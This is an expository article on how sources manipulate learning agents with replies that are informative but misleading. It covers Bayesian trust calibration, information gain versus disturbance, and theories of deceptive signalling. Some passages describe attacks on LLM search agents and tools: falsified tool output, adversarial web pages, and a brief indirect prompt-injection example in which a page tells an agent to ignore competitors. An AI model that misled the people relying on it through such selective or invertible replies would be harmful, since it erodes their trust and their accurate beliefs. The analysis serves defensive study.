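# How sources can manipulate the learning agents that query them: misleading but informative replies and trust calibration

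## How does an agent learn by asking, and where can a source interfere?

A learning agent is a person or machine that holds beliefs about the world and revises them as evidence arrives. Much of that evidence comes from querying sources, such as search engines, software tools or people who know more. Because the replies change the agent's beliefs, anyone who controls the replies can move those beliefs away from the truth, sometimes without stating anything false.

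An agent that learns by asking starts with some beliefs, picks a question, updates its beliefs on the reply, and then either asks again or acts. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) built this loop around a language model and tested it on Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies, say, a famous person from yes-or-no answers. In each round, the model lists candidates who fit every answer so far and proposes several questions. The system estimates how much each question would narrow the candidates down, asks the other player the best one, and records the answer for the next round. This method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to play. The same procedure works when the query is a web search or a call to an external program.

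A search agent is a language model that reads the web on a user's behalf, and the replies it gets are search results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. At each step the agent either sends more queries or stops and writes its answer. Each query returns a ranked list of results, each with an address, a title, a short snippet and often the text of the page. The user typically sees only the final recommendation.

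A tool can also be a source in this sense. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents a web search, a program that executes code, and a second language model that summarises documents. The second model returned five sentences per document and no source text, so the agent had nothing to check the summary against. When the researchers falsified the tools' output, the agents often passed on the false content.

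The third case, from *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025), is a learner that must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, alongside an expert who knows which option is best. The learner sees the payoffs the expert gets but not which option produced them. At each step it can learn from either its own latest try or the expert's, so consulting the expert means giving up what it would have learned from its own.

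### Updating on a reply

Bayes' rule states how far a reply should move a belief. Take an agent that wants to know whether a bridge is open. Before asking, it gives "open" a probability of 50%. This is its prior. It then consults a traffic website that is right 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed, and the website reports that the bridge is open. The probability the agent should hold after the reply is the posterior:

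P(open | reply "open") = P(reply "open" | open) × P(open) / P(reply "open")

The first term on the right, the probability of the reply if the bridge is open, is called the likelihood, and here it is 0.8. The denominator is the total probability of getting that reply, which is 0.8 × 0.5 for a correct reply when the bridge is open plus 0.2 × 0.5 for a mistaken one when it is closed. So the posterior is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. Counting days gives the same result. Out of 100 days, the bridge is open on 50, and the website reports "open" on 40 of them. It also reports "open" on 10 of the 50 closed days, so 40 of its 50 "open" reports are correct.

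The posterior after one answer becomes the prior for the next question. If a second website, also right 80% of the time, also reports "open", the agent's confidence rises from 80% to about 94%. If it reports "closed" instead, the agent's confidence falls back to 50%. These figures hold only if the two websites make their mistakes independently. If the second one copies the first, its report adds nothing, and an agent that counts it anyway becomes too confident.

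Language models can follow Bayes' rule closely under some conditions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compared the probabilities that models stated with the exact ones. In one test, a model had to identify which of eight invented protein classes it had been given, using up to six experiments. Models that answered without reasoning first drifted far from the correct posterior after a few experiments, and by the end gave the true class over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, newer models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. In a harder version, where no formula gives the likelihoods, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. When it could run code, it matched the ideal agent there too.

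In the protein test, though, the prompt gave the probability of each hidden attribute for each class, and of each result given those attributes. The model could use these to calculate the likelihoods it needed, or to approximate them in the harder version. An agent reading a website isn't given such probabilities. It has to make its own assumption about how the website's reports relate to the truth, and if that assumption is wrong, accurate arithmetic won't correct it.

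### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Three quantities from information theory make it possible to measure what a reply does. The first is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum is over the possible values of X, and using base-2 logarithms gives the entropy in bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a 50–50 question, 0.72 bits at 80–20, and zero at certainty. *Entropy in Science of Science* (2025) describes entropy as the average information gained when the event happens, so the more uncertain the agent was, the more it learns by finding out.

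Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly one set of probabilities, Q, stands in for another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time and someone believes it is fair, the divergence is 0.28 bits. *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory* (2018) explains the divergence as the speed at which data show that a hypothesis is wrong. At 0.28 bits per toss, 36 tosses typically give odds of about a thousand to one against the coin being fair. The order of the two distributions matters, so if the coin is fair and someone believes it lands heads 80% of the time, the divergence is 0.32 bits.

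The divergence becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to something that can happen. Filbry and colleagues prevented this in their scoring by raising every stated probability below one in a million to that floor. If an agent has assigned zero probability to the truth, no later reply can raise it by Bayes' rule.

Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one thing from learning another:

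I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X|Y) is the average entropy that remains in X once Y is known. The agent starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the bridge and has 0.72 bits left after either report, so the website's report provides 0.28 bits of information. This matches the coin example because mutual information also equals the average divergence of the posterior from the prior, and here the posterior is 80–20 and the prior 50–50.

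Mutual information is symmetric, so the information a reply is expected to give about the truth equals the uncertainty about the reply minus the uncertainty about it that would remain if the truth were known. Choudhury and colleagues use this form to choose questions. They illustrate it with a game of guessing who someone is, in which the player already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to whether he is European has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the player knew who he was, so the question should yield 0.80 bits. The answer to whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain if the player knew who he was, so that question should yield only about 0.01 bits.

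An agent that chooses questions this way computes its expected information gain, the gain it predicts before asking. This prediction depends on the agent's own likelihoods. If those are wrong, the agent may choose poor questions as well as misread the replies.

### The reply rule and the assumed reply rule

Every source has a reply rule, which is the set of probabilities with which it gives each reply in each state of the world. The agent usually can't see this rule, so it takes the likelihoods for its Bayesian update from an assumed reply rule, the one it believes the source follows.

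Suppose the bridge report comes from a café on the far bank, which loses customers when people think the bridge is closed. The agent mistakes the café's website for an ordinary traffic service that is right 80% of the time. In fact, the café reports "open" on 90% of open days and 60% of closed days. The prior is still 50%.

| | Reports "open" when open | Reports "open" when closed | Chance of open after "open" | Chance of open after "closed" |
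|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reply rule | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Actual reply rule | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The agent happens to interpret "closed" correctly, but it treats "open", the report it gets three times out of four, as much stronger evidence than it is. It also overestimates how much it will learn by asking. It expects 0.28 bits, but the café's reports provide only 0.09 bits, even to a reader who knows the café's habits. The reports do contain some information about the bridge, but the agent misinterprets them.

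Some systems state explicitly how they assume a source will reply. *Value of Information* (2026) describes an agent that, before asking a user a question, has a language model predict how the user would answer if a given hypothesis were true. Choudhury and colleagues' system does the same, keeps those predictions fixed as the conversation goes on, and discards any candidate that makes a past answer too improbable. This works when the opponent is honest, but a false "no" to the question about Europe would eliminate the European the player is trying to name, and the check against past answers would keep him out for the rest of the game. Predicted and actual replies can also differ without anyone being at fault, and the difference need not ruin the results. The system also did well at recommending films when the model answering the questions differed from the one predicting the answers.

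In most language-model agents, the assumed reply rule is not written down, so an observer can infer it only from how much the agent's answers change when a source reports something.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues study a learner that assumes every payoff it sees from an expert came from the best option, when the expert may be choosing some other way. As observations accumulate, the learner's beliefs settle on the hypothesis that best predicts those payoffs, as measured by the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the expert picks a poor option only occasionally, this is usually still the true hypothesis, but the learner reaches it more slowly. If the expert picks options to mislead and does so often enough, the learner becomes confident in a false hypothesis.

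### What the adversary can and cannot do

The adversary is a source with an interest in what the agent comes to believe, or someone who controls such a source. It can choose the content of the replies, and therefore the reply rule. It cannot alter the agent's code or updating procedure, and it can influence the agent's beliefs only through replies. The worst case for the agent is an adversary that knows both the true state of the world and the reply rule the agent assumes, because it can then predict how each reply will change the agent's beliefs.

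The attacker's powers vary between studies. Chen and colleagues let their attacker publish web pages, and assume that at least one of them turns up whenever the agent searches on the targeted topic. This assumption favors the attacker, since getting a page to rank is hard. The attacker can't change the search engine's ranking algorithm or the agent's system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), memory, internal reasoning or tool settings, and it controls no government or university sites. Yang and colleagues simulate a fault inside the tool and change only the part of its output that bears on the answer. The most restricted adversary is the expert in the setting where Jarne Ornia and colleagues have the learner estimate how far to trust it. This expert can choose which option to draw a real payoff from but can't invent one.

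Manipulation by replies differs from indirect prompt injection, which *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) defines as inducing a model to follow instructions embedded in outside content. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) illustrates the difference with two web pages selling airline tickets. One tells the agent to ignore cheaper competitors, and the other promises a 90% refund that may never come. A filter that looks for commands would miss the second page because it contains none. Manipulation by replies also differs from data poisoning, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) define in *Adversarial Machine Learning* as an attack where the attacker controls part of the data a model trains on. Data poisoning therefore does its damage before the agent asks anything.

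## Can a single reply be both informative and misleading?

A single reply can be both informative and misleading, because it can leave an agent more certain but further from the truth. "Informative" can mean that a reply reduces the agent's uncertainty, changes the agent's beliefs a great deal, or brings them closer to the truth, and these effects don't always occur together.

### Three ways to measure one reply

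Suppose an agent wants to know which of four stops a bus leaves from and considers A, B, C and D equally likely. The bus leaves from A. The agent asks a source, and after the reply it assigns a probability of 90% to B, 10% to A, and 0% to C and D.

The agent's entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.47 bits, so the agent is much less uncertain. The belief shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, is also large, at 1.53 bits.

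But the probability of the true stop has dropped from 25% to 10%. Belief accuracy is the logarithm of that probability, so it has gone from −2 bits to −3.32, a loss of 1.32 bits:

change in accuracy = log₂ [P(true state | reply) / P(true state)]

Each bit gained doubles the probability the agent gives to the truth, and each bit lost halves it. A reply is misleading if it lowers this probability, whether or not the reply is literally false.

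The agent can't see the loss. Its new beliefs give a 90% chance that B is right and it has gained 1.85 bits of accuracy, and a 10% chance that A is right and it has lost 1.32 bits. The average is a gain of 1.53 bits, which equals the belief shift. This average is never negative, so an agent that judges a reply by its own posterior never concludes that the reply made it less accurate.

In the opposite case, an agent is 90% sure a bridge is open when it is closed, and a reply lowers its confidence to 50%. Its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, so by that measure it has lost information. But the probability it gives to the truth has risen from 10% to 50%, a gain of 2.32 bits. The belief shift is 0.74 bits.

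### Negative information in security research

Computer security researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to measure how much a program reveals about a secret. *Belief in Information Flow* (Clarkson, Myers and Schneider) describes an attacker who knows that a password is A, B or C and is 98% sure it is A, when it is actually C. The attacker tries A, the program rejects it, and the attacker now gives B and C a 50% chance each. The attacker's uncertainty has risen by 0.84 bits, so a measure based on uncertainty would show no leak. But the attacker's belief has become more accurate by 5.64 bits, which is more than the number of bits needed to store the password, because the attacker started out so wrong. If the attacker then tries B and fails, only C is left, and accuracy improves by 1 more bit. Gains from successive replies add up, so the total here is 6.64 bits.

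In another of their examples, a program displays a secret bit correctly 99% of the time and inverts it the other 1%. The attacker knows this and updates by Bayes' rule. The table gives their results for four cases and adds the belief shift, calculated from the same probabilities.

| Probability of the true value before | Program's output | Probability of the true value after | Change in accuracy (bits) | Drop in entropy (bits) | Belief shift (bits) |
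|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Correct | 99% | +0.99 | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50% | Inverted | 1% | −5.64 | +0.92 | 0.92 |
| 99% | Inverted | 50% | −0.99 | −0.92 | 2.33 |
| 1% | Correct | 50% | +5.64 | −0.92 | 2.33 |

The top two rows have the same drop in entropy and the same belief shift, although one attacker has nearly learned the secret and the other is almost certain of the wrong value. Only the change in accuracy distinguishes them. The misled attacker knows exactly how the program behaves and has made no mistake, but it was unlucky.

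Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) later showed that this can't happen with a deterministic program, one that always gives the same output for the same input. The true state always predicts the output the attacker sees, so the output can rule out false states but never count against the true one. The result depends on the attacker knowing the program. A café that reports the bridge "open" every day follows a deterministic rule, but an agent that mistakes it for a traffic service with 80% accuracy will still go from 50% to 80% confidence in "open" on a day when the bridge is closed, and lose 1.32 bits.

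The café from the previous section, which reports "open" on 60% of closed days, shows both causes. On a closed day, the mistaken agent also loses 1.32 bits from an "open" report. A reader who knew how reliable the café's reports are would raise the probability of "open" only to 60% and lose 0.32 bits. The remaining 1 bit comes from misreading the report.

A similar measure appears in work on nuclear disarmament. A country that dismantles warheads has to convince a foreign inspector that they are real without revealing their design. Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, point out that the entropy of the inspector's beliefs also falls when the inspector becomes convinced of a wrong value, though the owner would not consider this a leak. They therefore measure what the inspector learns about a particular warhead by the change in the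 logarithm of the probability the inspector assigns to its true properties. A single misleading reading can make this change negative, but the average over many readings cannot be negative, because they assume that the inspector understands the measurement perfectly. In simulations of 10,000 warheads with up to 100 measurements each, their measure tracked the accuracy of the inspector's best estimate more closely than entropy did.

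### How one reply can count for and against the truth

The change in accuracy has another name in information theory, pointwise mutual information. Ordinary mutual information is its average over all states and replies. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, split it into a positive and a negative part:

change in accuracy = [−log₂ P(reply)] − [−log₂ P(reply | true state)]

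The positive part is how surprising the reply was overall, and the negative part is how surprising it was given the truth. If the truth made the reply more likely than it was on average, the positive part is larger and the reply helps; otherwise, it misleads.

In the bus example, suppose the source gives that reply 10% of the time when the bus leaves from A, 90% of the time when it leaves from B, and never otherwise. The overall probability of the reply is 25%, so the positive part is 2 bits. Its probability given the truth is 10%, so the negative part is 3.32 bits. The difference is the 1.32 bits the agent lost.

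Finn and Lizier explain the two parts by what a reply excludes. Before asking, the agent spreads its probability over every combination of stop and reply. The reply it receives then rules out every combination with a different reply. The false stops together had 75% of the probability and lose 52.5 percentage points, which is the informative exclusion. The true stop had 25% and loses 22.5 points, which is the misinformative exclusion. The true stop has therefore lost 90% of its probability, while the false stops have lost only 70% of theirs. When the agent rescales the remaining probabilities to total 100%, the true stop's probability is 10%, down from 25%.

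The split follows from four requirements. First, the change in accuracy must equal one non-negative part minus another. Second, each part must vary in a consistent direction with the size of the exclusions. Third, an event can't misinform about itself. Fourth, each part must come to the same total whether two pieces of evidence arrive together or one after the other. Only this pair of formulas meets all four. The split is less clean than hoped, because the positive part grows with both kinds of exclusion. A large positive part means the reply was specific, which gives it more potential to inform, but some of what it excluded may have belonged to the truth.

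The same net gain can also come from different positive and negative parts. In one of their examples, two observations each raise accuracy by 0.42 bits. One has a positive part of 0.42 bits and no negative part, while the other has a positive part of 1.42 bits and a negative part of 1 bit. The split doesn't show whether an agent has misread its source, because both parts are calculated from the same probabilities. If the agent got those probabilities by assuming the wrong reply rule, both parts describe its assumptions.

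### Skyrms's account of misinformation

Philosophers have used a model that David Lewis introduced in 1969 to debate what makes a signal misleading. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act that affects them both. Brian Skyrms applied information theory to this model in his 2010 book *Signals*. He describes a signal's content by listing how much it changes the logarithm of each state's probability (Godfrey-Smith 2012, *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*). For the bus reply, the list would be −1.32 for A, +1.85 for B, and minus infinity for C and D. Skyrms measures the amount of information by averaging this list, weighted by the new probabilities. This average is the belief shift, and the change in accuracy is the single entry for the true state.

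Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. He calls it deception if the sender does this systematically and gains by it at the receiver's expense.

The problem is counting every rise in a false state's probability as misleading. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis turn one of Skyrms's games into a story about mating. Females of a species are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers, and a male can't tell which kind he has met. Aquatic females can mate only in the water. The other two kinds do best on the beach, where they score 10 points instead of 2. The male scores 8 on the beach, but he would score 10 with a terrestrial female on dry land or an amphibious one in the water. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females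 send a different one. When the male sees the shared signal, he assigns a 50% probability to each of the two possible kinds and goes to the beach.

On Skyrms's account, this is deception because, whichever of the two females is present, the signal raises the probability of the other from a third to a half, and the one who is present gains at the male's expense. Skyrms used a variant of the game to argue, against Kant, that universal deception can be stable.

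Godfrey-Smith objects that the signal is simply true. It means "terrestrial or amphibious", and the female just doesn't say which. "To tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth," he writes. Fallis and Lewis compare the case to a street performer's game with a ball under one of three cups. When someone turns over the third cup and finds it empty, the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from a third to a half. The male's probabilities change in exactly the same way, and nobody would say that the empty cup was misleading.

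They also show that a change and its reversal can both count as misinformation under Skyrms's test. Suppose the first of three states is true, and the probabilities go from a third each to 40%, 40% and 20%. This counts as misinformation because the second state, which is false, has become more probable. Going back to a third each also counts as misinformation, because the third state, which is also false, becomes more probable.

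Godfrey-Smith proposes treating the probabilities after a signal as an estimate of the truth. He argues that the receiver needs to know how the world probably is, not how much the probabilities have changed. He measures the estimate's distance from the truth as −log₂ of the probability given to the actual state, which is belief accuracy with the sign reversed. If the receiver gives the actual state 50%, the estimate is 1 bit from the truth, however the other 50% is divided among the other states.

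Fallis and Lewis call a signal misleading if it makes the whole set of probabilities less accurate, but they leave open how to measure accuracy. With two states, the choice of measure makes no difference, because any probability the true state loses goes to the false one. With three or more, measures can disagree. Suppose the probability of the true state falls from 30% to 28%, while the probabilities of two false states go from 60% and 10% to 36% each. Accuracy falls slightly on the logarithmic measure. It improves on the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors on all the states, because the agent no longer favors one false answer so strongly. Defining a misleading reply by the probability of the truth therefore takes a side in an open debate, though the choice matters only when the measures disagree.

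### Does deception require intent or benefit?

A reply can mislead by accident, so lowering the probability of the truth isn't enough for deception. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to cause a false belief intentionally. Fallis and Lewis consider this too narrow. A big bet at poker may deceive an opponent by creating doubt without producing an outright false belief, and an insect's appearance can mislead predators without the insect intending them to believe anything.

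They agree with Skyrms that benefit to the sender can take the place of intent, because it explains why she keeps sending the misleading signal. But they object to his measure of benefit, which compares the sender's payoff with what she would get if the receiver knew the truth. In their counterexample, a signal lowers the probability of the true state from a half to a third and earns the sender 4 points, whereas she would get 0 if the receiver knew the truth. Another signal, which is uninformative, would earn her 12. The misleading signal earns less than her average of 4.5 in that state, so natural selection would make it rarer. She benefits by Skyrms's test, but the benefit doesn't explain why she sends the signal. They also drop the requirement that the receiver lose out, because people tell white lies for the listener's own good, and the listener's loss doesn't explain why the sender sends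 a signal.

Godfrey-Smith instead calls a use of a signal deceptive if it would undermine the signaling system by becoming more common. For example, a male vervet monkey may give a false alarm call to keep a rival away. This works only because other monkeys mostly give the call when there is a predator. If false alarms became common enough, listeners would stop responding.

To distinguish this view from their own, Fallis and Lewis change the mating game. Terrestrial and amphibious females now have a signal each, but send the other's signal two times in nine. When an amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal, the probability the male assigns to the truth falls from 33% to 22%. He goes to the beach after either signal, which suits her perfectly, so Fallis and Lewis count this as deception. Godfrey-Smith's test counts it as harmless, because the male would still go to the beach if amphibious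 females always sent the terrestrial signal. When an amphibious female sends her own signal, the probability he assigns to the truth rises to 78%. But the test counts this accurate signal as deceptive, because the male would take amphibious females to the water instead if they sent it more than eight times in nine.

Fireflies are a problem for Fallis and Lewis's own account. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males it attracts. Once the males' responses have adapted to the mimicry, the signal raises the probability of each kind of female by the same proportion and rules out only the possibility that neither is present. Fallis and Lewis accept that the signal is then neither misleading nor deceptive, though it was misleading when the mimicry began.

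| Case | Skyrms | Godfrey-Smith | Fallis and Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of female share one signal | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Amphibious female sends the terrestrial signal | Deceptive | Not deceptive, as Fallis and Lewis apply his test | Deceptive |
| Amphibious female sends her own signal | Not deceptive | Deceptive, as Fallis and Lewis apply his test | Not deceptive |
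| Firefly mimicry after males have adapted | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |

Whether the firefly's flash is misleading depends on what the receiver assumes. The same flash misled males while they treated it as a reliable sign of a mate, and stopped misleading them once their responses reflected how often predators sent it. In the terms of the previous section, the males' assumed reply rule had come to match the actual one.

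A single reply from a faulty thermometer can do an agent the same damage as one from a dishonest seller. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (Finn and Lizier, 2018) accordingly uses "misinformation" without implying any intention to mislead. It applies the term to typically helpful information that turns out to mislead in a particular case. The source's motives matter more for predicting its next reply, because a source that gains from misleading the agent has a reason to do it again. It may do so by reporting only the facts that suit it.

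### When some errors cost more than others

All of these measures leave out what is at stake. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that Skyrms's account therefore classifies some signals as exploitative when they are not. He treats sender and receiver as jointly running a communication channel, and measures how badly it serves each of them by how far their payoff falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the original mating game, going to the beach gives the male a shortfall of 0.2 and the female none. If the male knew her type and chose what was best for him, he would have no shortfall and hers would be 0.8, so the vague signal looks more like a reasonable compromise than a trick.

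Privacy researchers have made a similar objection to measuring accuracy by the probability of the truth. Balsa (2023), in *Privacy engineering through obfuscation*, notes that such measures ignore which wrong answer an attacker arrives at. Someone hiding their location may care a great deal whether the attacker's guess is one street away or in another city. The alternative that Balsa discusses, expected estimation error, weights each answer by its cost. For a single reply, it comes to:

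expected cost = Σ P(agent settles on answer | reply) × cost of that answer, given the truth

Balsa's full version also averages over the possible states and replies.

This can reverse the verdict on the bus reply. Suppose stop B is across the street from A, so going there by mistake delays the agent by two minutes, while C and D are across town and would delay it by an hour. If the agent picks each stop with the probability it assigns to that stop, its expected delay is 30.5 minutes before asking and 1.8 minutes after the misleading reply. A different reply that left A at 30% and D at 70% would improve accuracy by 0.26 bits but raise the expected delay to 42 minutes.

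So the probability an agent assigns to the truth is a poor guide to how well it will do in a particular task if some errors are much worse than others. But a cost-based measure requires someone to specify the costs and how the agent acts on its beliefs. Balsa also points out that expected estimation error mixes the effect of the reply with what the attacker already knew, since an attacker with excellent prior knowledge will do well whatever the reply. Comparing the expected cost before and after the reply, as in the bus example, separates the two but still requires those specifications. Macdonald and Kemp take a middle course by measuring accuracy separately for each property of a warhead and letting the owner give more weight to the secrets that matter most.

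How much an error matters can also change while the facts stay the same. If the bus is about to leave, a wrong stop across the street is as useless as one across town. The misleading reply then cuts the agent's chance of catching the bus from 25% to 10%.

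## How is information gain separated from disturbance?

A single reply can mislead an agent by chance, so judging a source fairly requires averaging the effect of many replies on the agent's accuracy. That average equals the information the replies carry about the state of the world minus the accuracy the agent loses by misreading them.

### Deriving the identity

We assume for now that the agent's prior for each state, p(x), matches how often that state occurs. Let p(x, y) be how often state x and reply y occur together. The correct posterior after reply y is p(x | y), which follows from Bayes' rule and the source's actual reply rule. The agent's own posterior, b(x | y), may differ.

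If the true state is x and the reply is y, the agent's accuracy changes by log₂ [b(x | y) / p(x)]. Averaged over all combinations of state and reply, this comes to:

average change = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [b(x | y) / p(x)]

Multiplying and dividing by the correct posterior leaves the ratio unchanged but turns it into two factors:

b(x | y) / p(x) = [p(x | y) / p(x)] × [b(x | y) / p(x | y)]

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average splits too. Turning the second ratio upside down makes its sign negative:

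average change = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x | y) / p(x)] − Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x | y) / b(x | y)]

The first sum is the mutual information between state and reply. In the second, the terms for any one reply add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct posterior to the agent's, multiplied by how often that reply occurs. The result is:

average change = I(X;Y) − Σ p(y) D(p(x | y) ‖ b(x | y))

The first term is the information gain and the second is the disturbance, and neither can be negative. The gain depends only on the states and the source's actual reply rule, while the disturbance also depends on how the agent interprets the replies.

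The café's bridge reports have an information gain of 0.09 bits. The agent that mistakes the café for a traffic service misreads only the reply "open", which makes it 80% confident that the bridge is open when it should be 60% confident. That is a divergence of 0.15 bits. The café replies "open" three times out of four, so the average disturbance is 0.11 bits. Each query therefore leaves the agent about 0.02 bits worse off on average.

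Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, derives the same formula and calls the net change "meaningful information", because it depends on the meaning the receiver attaches to a message. Other authors use the terms differently. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) gives "information gain" as another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself. Balsa uses the term for one attacker's change in accuracy, and calls mutual information "information leakage".

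Quantum physics also pairs information with disturbance, because a quantum measurement provides information about a system but also changes it. *Adversarial Information Gain in Non-Ideal Quantum Measurements* (Muñoz-Moller, Leppäjärvi and Heinosaari, 2026) works out how much a hidden adversary could learn through a measuring device if the adversary causes the noise that the device's user sees. In this quantum sense, disturbance is a change to the thing measured, whereas a false report about a bridge changes only beliefs about the bridge.

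### A yes-or-no question

The identity becomes simpler when there are two equally likely answers and the source is right with the same probability, r, whichever is true. The agent's trust, t, is the probability it gives to the source reporting truthfully, so after a reply it gives the reported answer probability t. The average change in accuracy is then:

net change = [1 − H(r)] − D(r ‖ t)

Here H(r) is the entropy of a question whose two answers have probabilities r and 1 − r, and D(r ‖ t) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability r and one that lands heads with probability t.

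The gain, 1 − H(r), is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, a communication line that flips each bit with a fixed probability. *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) derives this standard result. A line that flips 90% of its bits has the same capacity as one that flips 10%, because a receiver who knows the flip rate can reverse every bit, leaving only 10% wrong.

Trust can combine several suspicions about a source. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) uses the word for the weight an agent puts on the reply rule a source claims to follow, with the rest going to an alternative. Suppose a website claims to be right 95% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If an agent gives that claim a weight of 80% and gives 20% to the possibility that the website answers at random, its overall probability of a truthful report, t in the formula, is 86%.

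Suppose the website is actually right 70% of the time. An agent that takes its claim at face value has 95% trust in it. The gain is 0.12 bits and the disturbance is 0.47 bits, so the agent loses 0.35 bits per reply on average. A correct reply adds 0.93 bits, but a false one subtracts 3.32, and 30% of replies are false. For the more suspicious agent, with 86% trust, gain and disturbance nearly cancel.

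A habitual liar who is right only 10% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information per reply, far more than this website. What the agent learns from those replies depends entirely on how much it trusts the liar.

| Source | Right | Agent's trust | Information gain (bits) | Disturbance (bits) | Net change (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 70% | 95% | 0.12 | 0.47 | −0.35 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 90% | 0 | 0.74 | −0.74 |
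| Habitual liar | 10% | 90% | 0.53 | 2.54 | −2.00 |
| Habitual liar | 10% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Habitual liar | 10% | 10% | 0.53 | 0 | +0.53 |

The agent with 90% trust loses 2.0 bits per reply, so the probability it gives to the truth typically falls to a quarter of what it was. The agent with 50% trust treats the replies as noise and does not change its beliefs. The agent with 10% trust takes "yes" as strong evidence for "no", and learns as much from the liar as it would from an informant who is right 90% of the time.

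### Why average harm requires misreading

An agent that knows the source's reply rule and updates by Bayes' rule always reaches the correct posterior, so its disturbance is zero. Since the gain can't be negative, asking can't make the agent less accurate on average.

Macdonald and Kemp derive a stronger version, which applies to each state separately. If the true state is x, the average change in accuracy for an agent that knows the rule is:

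average change in state x = D(p(y | x) ‖ p₀(y))

This is the divergence between the replies the source gives in that state and the replies the agent expected overall, p₀(y). It's never negative, even if the agent's prior is wrong. For example, on closed days, a reader who knows the café's habits loses 0.32 bits from each "open" report. But 40% of the reports on those days are "closed", and the reader gains 0.68 bits from each of them, for an average gain of 0.08 bits per report.

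The mistaken agent loses an average of 0.52 bits on days when the bridge is closed and gains an average of 0.48 bits on days when it is open. The overall loss of 0.02 bits greatly understates the café's success, because the café only needs to mislead people when the bridge is closed.

To leave an agent less accurate, on average, than if it had never asked, an adversary must get the agent to misread the replies, but it can keep the agent ignorant just by saying nothing useful. This difference underlies a disagreement about how to define deception. The economist Joel Sobel counts a message as deceptive if the sender could have produced more accurate beliefs with a different message, so even a receiver who knows the sender's rule can be deceived. Braghieri instead compares the receiver's beliefs with the prior. In his definition, the sender always sends the deceptive message in the given state,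 so a receiver who knew the rule could only become more confident of the truth on seeing it. Deception therefore requires a receiver who is wrong about the rule. Braghieri's example is a celebrity who answers "no comment" when a tabloid asks about her love life. She withholds information, which lowers the gain in the identity without adding disturbance, but few people would call that deceiving the journalist.

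Knowing the rule doesn't help an agent that updates badly. The derivation made no assumption about how the agent reached its posterior, so arithmetic errors count as disturbance too. Braghieri shows how large these errors can be, using data from an experiment by Ambuehl and Li. Ambuehl and Li told people that two states were equally likely and that a signal was right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, then paid them for stating accurate posteriors. With the 60% signal, more than half of the subjects would have been more accurate if they had ignored it. That signal provides only 0.03 bits, and someone who treats it as 70% reliable loses slightly more than that. The share of people who lost accuracy was smaller for more informative signals.

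When people also have to guess the reply rule, an ordinary change of audience can make answers mislead them. In another experiment that Braghieri reanalyses, college students said whether they agreed that the US government should pay reparations for slavery. Among those promised anonymity, 78% of liberals and 27% of moderates and conservatives agreed. Among those given hints that other participants would see their answers, 76% and 50% agreed. A second group of students saw the anonymous figures and forecast the public ones. Given the beliefs their forecasts implied, about half of this second group would have judged a student's politics less accurately after hearing the student's public answer, and the average gain in accuracy was close to zero.

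This can happen without any lies aimed at the listener. If the two political groups are equally large, a public answer gives 0.05 bits of information about which group a student belongs to. For a listener who assumes that students answer in public as they do in private, the disturbance is also about 0.05 bits, which cancels the gain.

### Noise and invertible lies

The coin flip and the habitual liar in the table both harm an agent that trusts them, but the remedies differ. The coin flip's replies contain no information, so the agent can do no better than ignore them and needs another source to learn anything. The liar's replies still contain 0.53 bits each, which the agent can recover once it learns to reverse them.

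This creates a trade-off for the adversary, because lies do more damage than noise while the agent believes them but give it a usable signal if it realizes they are lies. Braghieri proves an extreme version for yes-or-no questions with two possible replies. Holding the agent's beliefs fixed, replies that perfectly reveal the truth are the most valuable to an agent that knows which reply goes with which answer, and the most harmful to one that has them reversed. To exploit this, the adversary needs to know only which answer the agent takes each reply to support, not the agent's prior or the decision it faces.

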